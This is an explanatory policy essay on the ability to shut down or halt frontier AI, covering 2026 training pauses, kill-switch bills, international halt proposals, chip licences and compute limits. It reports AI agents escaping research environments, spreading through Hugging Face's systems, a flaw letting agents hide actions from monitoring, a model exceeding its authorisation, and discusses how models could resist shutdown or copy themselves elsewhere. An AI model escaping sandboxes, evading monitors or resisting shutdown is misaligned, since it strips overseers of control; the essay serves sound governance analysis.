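OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October. The 11 days in the headline count from 20 September, but OpenAI first stopped one run and decided on the wider pause afterwards, so the wider pause must have been somewhat shorter.

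The public learned on 23 October that the pause had ended about three weeks earlier. OpenAI had set the condition for resuming and decided by itself that the condition was met. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had published vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems in an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected the safeguards it relies on, but they had not verified the fixes.

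The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was also shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by early December, and thezvi calls it the latest frontier model in *AI #197*. OpenAI gave up one version and perhaps two months of sales, which is a real sacrifice but a much smaller one than withdrawing a model that customers already depend on.

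Anthropic's delay is the only one in the table that didn't follow an incident. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, because it wanted a higher safety standard than it had at the time. It also paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to do research on future ones.

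UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of Anthropic's engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continue and will make up for part of the delay. Amodei announced this 11 days after his company raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market launch in history, when investors were presumably watching for anything that might slow its growth.

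### Calls for a slower pace

The heads of both companies want the whole industry to slow down but not stop. Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are great. He thinks developers can build AI safely if they go slowly enough. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he doesn't say what evidence would change his mind.

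Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay on the same day. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that they said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. They write that the September pause put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, and that the company often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. They want shared standards so that careful companies don't fall behind.

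OpenAI proposes basing such standards on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and says that it will publish its own progress on it. According to the race model, publishing this could backfire, because developers take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. But developers can't agree to stop at a threshold that nobody can measure. The race model also covers only information about capability. Evidence that a rival is being careful might reduce enmity, and Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors can't take effect without such evidence.

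*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the critic thezvi, argues that Anthropic undermines its own appeal by racing towards superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, which makes others run faster in both races. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field and that a company can set an example without being first, but he wants to stay in front because the example then has more force. In the race model, a lead also lets the leader be careful, but only if it uses the lead for precautions and doesn't try to extend it.

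Frontier developers still seem some way from agreeing on how to pace AI development. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported in October that Altman had presented three pacing proposals to his staff. The article predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to get all the frontier developers to agree on one. Anthropic plans to publish a framework for the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). President Trump said in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

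### What a longer stop would cost

The pauses show that a frontier developer can stop some work despite competition. Leaders at two companies in a close race had the authority to halt valuable work and did so, at one company without an incident forcing the decision. In that respect, either the incentives to keep going are weaker than the race model suggests, or public scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident has offset them.

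The pauses were also short compared with the companies' leads. If the best closed models are four months ahead of the best open-weight ones, OpenAI's 11-day pause used up about 9% of that lead, and Anthropic's six-week pause will use up about a third. A six-month pause would use up all of it and leave the company selling models weaker than ones anyone can download. The comparison is rough because a delay in training doesn't translate exactly into a delay in capability, and rivals with closed models may be less than four months behind. But it suggests why a developer might accept several short pauses and still refuse a long one.

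None of the pauses took away a service that customers were using, either. OpenAI's work for customers continued during the August pause, and the activities that resumed after the September pause were training and internal use. Revenue kept coming in, and the pauses didn't test how well customers would manage without the models. They are therefore good evidence that a developer can stop research for a few weeks, but they tell us almost nothing about whether it could shut down its fleet.

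These pauses are also weak evidence about a stop with no fixed end. Each time OpenAI paused, it was waiting for a repair, such as closing a gap in a network, and staff could see when the repair was finished. A developer that suspected its best model of hiding its aims might have no repair to make and no test that would convincingly show when it was safe to resume. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. If it does, it will give up more of its lead while its rivals keep training. Neither company has yet done that for longer than a few weeks.

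## Laws that require or order a shutdown

No law required the pauses of 2026, and the companies set their own conditions for ending them. Lawmakers can change this by requiring developers to keep a working off-switch and by giving officials the power to order its use. The requirement helps a shutdown order reach every copy of a model. Without it, the developer may have no means of carrying out the order. The power to order a shutdown takes the decision away from the company, which could otherwise maintain the switch and never use it.

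Even a flawless switch and a guaranteed decision to use it would not ensure a shutdown. In the earlier example, where each of the five conditions for a shutdown holds 90% of the time, they would raise the chance of success from 59% to 73%. Somebody would still have to notice the danger, the system might resist, and people might be unable to do without it.

### California's vetoed bill and Europe's stop button

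SB 1047, which both houses of the California Legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million. Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have needed a way to promptly stop the training and shut down every copy and derivative of the model that it controlled, and a written description of the conditions under which it would do so. The requirement did not cover copies of published weights held by others. The attorney general could have sued a developer, but no official could have ordered a shutdown on their own authority.

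Critics feared the bill would stifle innovation and crush open-source AI, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public." In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents but doesn't require an off-switch.

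The European Union put a similar duty into Article 14 of its AI Act, also in 2024, for "high-risk" systems. The Act defines these mainly by their use, such as hiring, policing or deciding who receives public benefits. Developers must design them so that the person overseeing a system can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The safe state matters for a system that controls machinery, because cutting the power could cause an accident.

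The duty doesn't apply yet, but it will cover systems like the one in the benefits office described earlier, if the office is in Europe. The director will then have a stop button that meets the law's requirements, but Article 14 doesn't require the office to keep enough clerks to use it without causing a huge backlog. General-purpose models come under other parts of the Act, which let the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act exempts research on models that aren't yet on the market.

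### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a U.S. House bill, combines the duty and the power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The details below come from the 13 July draft that Lieu published.

A system is covered if its developer used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud computing prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

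Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off all or particular users, and shut it down. Unlike SB 1047, the bill doesn't mention training. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

The power to give orders depends on a "covered incident", which is any of the following outside structured testing:

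- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its weights.

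Only the second of these requires that someone has been harmed, so officials could issue an order well before a catastrophe. But they would have to wait until an incident on the list had occurred, even if they had good evidence that a model would escape next week.

The Secretary decides whether there has been an incident, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and may then order any action proportionate to it. The company must carry out the order as soon as practicable, tell users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. It must also preserve the model's weights and operating records so investigators could study the model after the shutdown. Officials would then verify the company's compliance through audits or inspections.

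Most of the time, officials would learn of an incident from the company itself, which has 15 days to report it. A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so either fine could exceed its daily revenue. But a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, and the larger fine would be only 15% of that. If an order stopped all of the larger company's services, it would lose less by paying the fine than by obeying. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, and defying a judge is much riskier than paying a fine.

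The fines may also do little to keep switches working. The bill doesn't require anyone to test the switch before an emergency, and a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company repairs it within 30 days of discovering it. This encourages companies to admit the defects they find, but a company can avoid having to make repairs by not looking for defects.

### Whether it would have covered the July attack

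The bill's draft is dated the day Hugging Face evicted OpenAI's agents, a week before OpenAI learned that the agents were its own. The attack is a fair test of the draft because nobody could have written the draft with the attack in mind.

The bill excludes anything that happens in structured testing, and the agents were taking a test of hacking ability. Officials could argue that Hugging Face's servers were not part of any test. The bill's definition of red-teaming (testers attacking a system to find its faults) requires a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. OpenAI could respond that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

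A second difficulty is that the bill would probably not cover OpenAI's research model, because the company had never offered it to anyone. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, also took part in the attack. The Secretary might therefore have had the power to stop GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model, which was behind most of the attack.

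Even GPT-5.6 Sol might not have brought its developer under the law, because it came out in 2026 and so had no revenue in 2025. If "such technology" in the revenue test means a particular model, no model could bring its developer under the law in the year of its release, and developers often replace their models within a year. The sponsors are very unlikely to have intended this, and the Secretary could correct it in the first update.

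OpenAI's responders understood on 27 June what the agents were doing. If the bill had covered everything, its 15-day deadline for a report would have fallen on 12 July, a day after the agents first took data from Hugging Face. The audits might have been more useful. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down the whole family of models, but another version turned up on 29 July. Inspectors checking that report against the company's records might have found that version sooner.

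### California's plan for emergency orders

Two years after his veto, Newsom told state agencies to recommend how to require a kill switch. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he gave the order on 18 September, after a series of attacks by AI agents. He also wanted companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", because SB 53 sets a high threshold for what they must report. The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in November.

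The report proposes that state officials be able to halt a model immediately if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a developer would have to obey the order while challenging it in court, but could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. After every order, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance.

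Unlike the House bill, this plan would let officials act on a threat before anything had happened, but only if the company couldn't or wouldn't deal with the danger itself. That condition could cause delays. On 27 June OpenAI's responders saw no need to stop its agents, so the company had neither tried and failed to stop them nor refused a request to do so. Before stepping in, an official would have had to find out about the run and then disagree with the company's judgement.

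Faster reporting would help with the first step. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the report would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. If the new rules counted the behaviour that the responders saw on 27 June as a critical incident, the state would have been notified by 29 June, 12 days before the breach.

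The article *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan says that developers would prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers. The procedures would cover stopping training, disabling agents and cutting off users. Independent experts would test them periodically and check that a model can't resist the shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Involving the cloud providers helps because a developer may be unable to enter the accounts where a cloud company runs its models.

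The value of these tests depends on the auditors who run them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies they examine. The report therefore suggests that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, so that developers no longer pick their own.

### Where the proposals stand

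None of these American proposals is law. The House sent the AI Kill Switch Act to committee, and the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu told CNBC in August that Congress should pass it "this year" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide whether to use it. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that on 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. The Senate never voted on the bill itself, so Kennedy can still pursue it through the ordinary process.

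Three other members of the House released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on the trade blog Bureau of AI, describes it as including a power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". States could adopt stronger rules.

California's recommendations need the state legislature's approval, and legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators to put "real shutdown authority into law." Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, has won a seat in Congress and pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there.

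### Misuse of the power

A government that can stop a dangerous model may also be able to stop one it merely dislikes. The House bill limits this risk by listing the conditions that allow an order and requiring a report to Congress after each one. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill also gives officials no direct access to a developer's servers. The company has to carry out the order, so there is no single government control that a politician could use or a hacker could take over.

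Some of the triggers are very broad, however. An agent that reads a file it was told to ignore may be pursuing a goal its operator didn't intend. If this happened in one session in 100,000 and a developer ran ten million sessions a day, there would be 100 possible incidents a day, and the Secretary could choose among them. After an incident, the Secretary may order a company to cut off users the Secretary considers likely to break its terms of service. Proportionality should rule this out for users who had no part in the incident, but a court might have to say so.

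Appeals would be slow for a company that has lost its revenue. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request is refused. A company earning $50 billion a year would lose nearly $1 billion in those seven days if the order stopped all its services. The company could also appeal to a federal appeals court. But if every appeal suspended the order, a dangerous system could keep running during the case, and AI agents can do serious damage within hours.

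Unlike California's plan, the House bill doesn't require the Secretary to lift an order when the danger has passed. A law could go further than California's plan by making orders expire after a week unless officials renewed them. This would limit the damage from a mistaken or malicious order and make officials more willing to act. Under the earlier rule, the probability of disaster needed to justify a shutdown is proportional to the cost of the shutdown. A one-week order that costs a thirteenth as much as a three-month shutdown is therefore justified at a thirteenth of the probability, if a week is long enough to deal with the danger.

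### A false sense of safety

Newsom's argument against SB 1047 applies to every law that requires or orders a shutdown. People who hear that AI now has a kill switch may stop worrying about models that the switch can't shut down. According to California's own report, it is hard to disable a model that is already running on independent servers.

Lieu replied in August that closed models, which developers can still switch off, were already hacking other companies. That is a good reason to start with them. The best closed model also has abilities that no downloadable model can match for some months after its release. The testing in California's plan is another answer, because a shutdown that fails in a test shows people how little they should rely on it. A law that only requires companies to declare that they have a switch would encourage people to rely on one that might not work.

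### Disruption at home and abroad

Rand Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill wouldn't require this of doctors, and would require it of the software's maker only if the maker earned at least $500 million from the software. But if the software ran on a covered model, an order to stop that model would stop the software too. The objection is therefore more serious than Paul's example suggests, because the bill wouldn't require most of the firms that an order would disrupt to prepare for one.

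The sponsors propose a graduated response in which officials would first slow a model where that is enough and shut it down fully only in the worst cases, according to a summary published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that people will trust AI with more if they know someone can stop it. He may be right, but relying on AI for more would also make a shutdown more disruptive.

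Customers abroad may fear the US government's power to shut down AI more than Americans do. A hospital in Lyon or Seoul could do nothing about the government's June 2026 order to Anthropic. Under the House bill, foreign customers would receive notice where practicable, but only the developer could appeal. A law with published triggers would still be more predictable than an order like the one in June. But the bill would not repeal the power the government used then, so it would give the government a second way to cut off foreign customers.

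Some of those customers might respond by moving to open-weight models, which they can run on their own machines. An American order would then not affect them or the models, even if one of the models turned out to be dangerous. An agreement to give allied governments a say before anyone issues an order might keep more customers on models that an order can shut down, but it would slow the decision.

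### Whether the laws would keep pace

Gradual change can make a law obsolete without anyone breaking it. The table compares the proposals on the features that matter most for this.

| Law or proposal | What it covers | Tests of the switch | Models not on offer | Regular review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training above 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million | Yearly outside audits of compliance | Covered from before training | An agency could change the first figure but not the second |
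| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Listed high-risk uses | Assessment before sale | Exempt during research | Yearly review of the list of uses |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million of computing power and $500 million of revenue | None required | Probably not covered | Yearly update of both definitions and of the rules for switches |
| California's 2026 report | Large developers | Periodic and independent | Covered at every stage | New guidance after each emergency order |

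A threshold set at a fixed sum of money becomes outdated as developers find cheaper ways to reach the same level of capability. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with about one eighty-sixth of the computing power. At equal prices, Kimi K2.5 would exceed the $100 million threshold only if the computing power for Grok 4 had cost more than $8.6 billion. If the price of computing power halves, a developer can also use twice as much before the law applies.

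The revenue test also lags because it uses the previous year's revenue. A company whose revenue grew from $40 million to $400 million to $4 billion over three years would become a covered entity only in the fourth year, after earning $4 billion in the third. The yearly update would let officials lower either figure, but against the wishes of the companies that the change brought in. If the threshold fell automatically unless officials decided otherwise, those who want a narrower law would have to persuade officials to stop it.

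A yearly test of the switch can also become outdated before the next test is due. Suppose the earlier developer, with a 99% chance of stopping its model in any one place, passes in January when the model is running in five places. If the number of places doubles every four months, there will be 40 by the next January, and the chance of stopping the model everywhere will have fallen from 95% to about 67%. Regulators could instead require a new test with each major model, or whenever the number of places has doubled.

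How a law treats internal models may matter more than any threshold it sets. OpenAI's trouble in 2026 began in research and training, which the House bill largely leaves out. SB 53, as published by the California Legislature, already requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but an assessment doesn't itself halt a model's training or use. California's new plan would go further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) says it would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and would let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, so officials could track it over time.

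All the emergency powers in these proposals depend on an event or an imminent threat, but reliance on AI grows without either. For example, when an office lets its last trained clerk go, there is no incident and nobody has to report it. The House bill comes closest to addressing this, because its rules could require a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Officials would have to review those rules every year and consider whether the measures in them could disrupt critical infrastructure. But the bill doesn't require anyone to measure that disruption, for instance with a drill, so officials might first learn how bad it is when they need to order a shutdown.

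## Preserving the ability to halt AI development worldwide

A national law can stop only the developers within its reach, while developers elsewhere catch up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

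Scher and his co-authors belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. The team wants governments to build the ability to halt AI development worldwide before they decide whether to use it.

### Having the ability and using it

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use the term "Off Switch" for the technology, laws and institutions that governments would need to halt frontier AI on demand. Using it would stop the work of a whole industry. Building it doesn't commit anyone to a halt, and governments could build it together even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

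Even people who expect AI to turn out well have a reason to want the ability to halt its development worldwide. Suppose there is a 5% chance that governments will one day have good reason to halt, and that halting would then bring the world a net benefit of $10 trillion. The ability to halt is then worth up to $500 billion, even though it will probably never be used.

Using the ability to halt AI development is much more contentious than preserving it. MIRI's team thinks superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably end in human extinction, so it wants a halt soon, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in making AI pursue the intended goals, among other conditions. They doubt that AI could do this research during a short pause, because the first systems able to do it might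 be untrustworthy.

Amodei rejects a halt and asks for a slower pace, but a slowdown would require many of the same tools. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a government must be able to monitor large training runs whether it wants to stop AI development, slow it or require particular safety techniques. A country that slows down also needs to know that its rivals are doing the same.

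Whether to have the ability to halt AI is not entirely separate from whether to use it, because some of the preparations are intrusive from the first day and a government that can halt AI may do so for bad reasons. Barnett and Scher concede that others could abuse the system for authoritarian ends. They compare four strategies and rate their own as low risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but medium risk for locking in a bad regime.

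### The parts of a halt

MIRI's draft agreement would stop the training of more capable general models but let people continue using existing ones. The benefits office from the earlier example could keep its AI system, so such a halt would be far less disruptive than shutting down everything developers run.

The agreement works mainly by monitoring chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them and they are expensive and specialised. Governments would first have to find the chips that companies already own, using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections, whistleblowers and spies. They would then move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres. New chips are easier to track because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones.

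Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, graded how ready the technology was for each part of a halt. "High" means no technical obstacle remains, and "low" means not even a working prototype exists.

| Part of a halt | Readiness of the simpler method | Readiness of the more ambitious method |
|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | High: shipment records and periodic inspections | Low: chips that report their own location |
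| Monitoring data centres | High: inspectors, cameras and controls at the site | Low: monitoring built into the chips |
| Limiting training | High: a limit on computing power | Medium: a limit based on measured capabilities |
| Limiting research | High: tracking key researchers | Medium: defining which research to ban |

Governments could therefore start with inspectors while engineers work on the rest. The grades describe only the technology, however. Inspectors could count the chips in a military data centre with existing tools, but they would need permission to enter it.

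The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban is strict enough that it would have blocked the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

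Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored data centre. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would need two weeks to reach the level that requires approval and about four years to reach the banned level.

Each government would also want proof that its rivals were complying. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep mistrust. AI is harder to inspect than missiles in one respect, because inspectors have to learn what chips are computing as well as count them.

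If they can't do that reliably, the owner can switch the chips off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that another country could check that they are off from the electricity a data centre draws and perhaps from thermal images. Any unrelated work in the same building might stop too, so the paper advises against housing important services alongside AI chips.

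The agreement would also restrict research that makes AI more capable in general, because better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so interviewing and tracking them is practical. Tracking people will achieve much less once AI systems can do the research themselves.

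Governments would need the legal authority to do all this. At home, they would need more than the shutdown powers that some legislators have proposed. Internationally, the draft puts in charge an executive council that would initially consist of the United States and China. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. It bases this on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which states should not postpone protection against irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. Lawyers still dispute what that principle requires, and a duty to regulate AI does not give anyone the right to inspect another country's data centres.

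Enforcement would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and export controls. As a last resort, members could disrupt a forbidden project, by force if necessary. A threat of force is credible only if their leaders fear the project more than a war.

### Chips that need a licence

Controls built into the chips could make a halt less dependent on inspectors. The best-known proposal comes from the Center for a New American Security, or CNAS, a think tank in Washington. CNAS (2024) proposed that AI chips have an operating licence, which could work like this:

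1. The manufacturer builds a security module into each chip, with a secret key that identifies it.
2. The owner applies for a licence and declares where the chip is and what it is for.
3. The issuer digitally signs a licence for that chip, valid for three months, say.
4. The module checks the signature and the expiry date, and lets the chip run.
5. When the licence expires, the module blocks the chip until the owner obtains a new one.

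To order a halt, the issuer would stop renewing the chips' licences. No signal has to reach the chips, so an owner can't evade the order by disconnecting them from the internet. Even a smuggled chip that nobody can find would stop when its licence ran out. This makes expiring licences much better than an ordinary kill switch at stopping every copy of a model.

Expiring licences would stop chips slowly, however. If three-month licences expire evenly over time, only a third of the chips will have stopped one month after renewals end. By comparison, OpenAI's agents took 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems. Weekly licences would stop chips faster, but a week-long fault at the issuer would then stop every licensed chip, including any that hospitals rely on.

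Some of the technology exists. A Wired article excerpted by CNAS reports that Nvidia's training chips already contain secure cryptographic modules. In November 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and the security start-up Mithril Security used a similar module in an Intel processor to show how such modules could prevent unauthorised use of an AI model.

A module that protects an owner from hackers is much easier to build than one that has to withstand tampering by the owner. CNAS therefore distinguishes between owners who have little wish to cheat, those who would cheat secretly and those who would cheat openly. A government in the last group could take thousands of chips apart in a laboratory until it found a weakness. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against such attackers among the unsolved problems. One possible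 defence is to spread thousands of separate licence checks across each chip, so that disabling a single module isn't enough. Ansari (2026) classifies 20 hardware controls in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and finds that engineers have hardly examined most of those that policy proposals rely on.

CNAS suggests starting with a software update for exported chips that ties an early form of the licence to the terms of the export permit. The update could come years before redesigned chips, but it would be easier to defeat. It would also miss chips already in the wrong hands, since their owners can refuse it.

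Old, unlicensed chips would remain a gap in control for years. Large cloud companies generally write off their servers over five or six years, and the chips can keep working for longer. Suppose there are 10 million unlicensed chips when licensed ones go on sale, and the total number of chips then doubles every year. After three years, the unlicensed chips would make up only an eighth of the total, but they could still supply 100 training runs of 100,000 chips each. Scher and colleagues insist on finding old chips because the danger depends on how many escape control, not on their share of the total.

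In August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips contain no kill switches and shouldn't, because a built-in switch would give hackers a target and damage trust in American technology. CNAS, by contrast, argued in a December 2024 primer that well-designed controls would allow narrower export restrictions, giving foreign customers less reason to look for non-American suppliers. Both could be right about different customers, since a buyer who would otherwise get no chips may accept a licence, while one who can already buy unrestricted chips has good reason to refuse. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Secure, Governable Chips*, which summarises the proposal's recommendations, says the US government should pay for better security by promising in advance to buy the improved chips.

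The hardest question is who would issue the licences, because China won't depend on chips that Washington can turn off. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) describes a more flexible module whose rules several governments would set together, such as a limit on the size of a training run. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, explain that such a module could also prove to a rival what a chip has done and will do.

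Sharing control doesn't remove the conflict, though. If every licence needs both an American and a Chinese signature, either government can shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign, but if one signature is enough, neither can stop the other. A compromise is to require both signatures only for the largest training runs, so that a dispute would delay new models but leave existing services running.

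### How progress erodes a compute limit

A limit on computing power becomes weaker as developers learn to do more with less. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take

10²⁶ / gᵗ

operations after t years. Barnett cites estimates of g ranging from 3 to 60. The table shows how soon the capability would fall below each of MIRI's limits if research continued.

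| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after three years | Falls below 10²⁴ after | Falls below 10²² after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

Regulators could lower the limits every year, but they would have to guess how fast. If they divided the limit by three each year while efficiency improved sixfold each year, the limit would be eight times too high after three years.

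Lower limits also affect many more people. To keep the same margin of safety with a threefold yearly gain, regulators would have to shrink the largest unmonitored group of chips from 16 to about five after one year, two after two years and 0.6 of a chip after three. A rule that began with companies' data centres would then apply to anyone who owned one powerful processor. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is one of their reasons for restricting research.

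Gradual progress gives regulators time to see the problem coming, but some advances come in one step. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. After a similar advance, a limit that had been safe could become too high within a day.

Governments have reason to set a limit early. At the threefold rate, if they acted today, they would have 4.2 years before the capability in the table could be reached with fewer than 10²⁴ operations. If they waited three years, they would have 1.2 years left, and at the sixfold rate it would already be too late. But an early limit will also ban some harmless work before anyone knows where the danger begins.

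Governments would find it hard to reverse other changes besides efficiency gains. Barnett sorts 15 ways of losing the ability to restrain AI by how hard they would be to undo.

| Reversal | What might happen |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Algorithms become much more efficient; a new method needs far less computing power; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; its weights become public; a model able to run and spread by itself gets out |
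| Difficult | Too many existing chips go untracked; chip production spreads; developers learn to train across many small sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more countries |
| Possible | Owners tamper with chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; threats of enforcement lack credibility |

The classification is Barnett's judgement, but there is a good reason for most of the top row. Nobody can erase knowledge of an algorithm once it has spread, whereas a government can change its policy on inspections.

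Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use chips as well as how they train models. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. The weights of leading open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no country can yet prove to another that it has deleted every copy.

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop another model that could cause a catastrophe directly. The first model to meet this definition may be close if METR is right that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Barnett also warns that nobody can tell in advance how much progress or how many untracked chips would be too much, so governments that wait for a clear signal may act too late.

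### Stopping an AI that has already spread

Axios quotes President Trump as saying that people will "always have something to stop them". *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, considers the worst case, in which a hostile AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. It examines three measures that the United States might take quickly and alone to stop such an AI.

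The first is to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere, where each would produce an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground. A strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then the AI might survive, because buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal walls reduces it tenfold, and data centres may be well shielded.

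The harm to people would be enormous. The explosions could wreck the power grids and communications that people would need to survive and fight whatever remained of the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and fire back.

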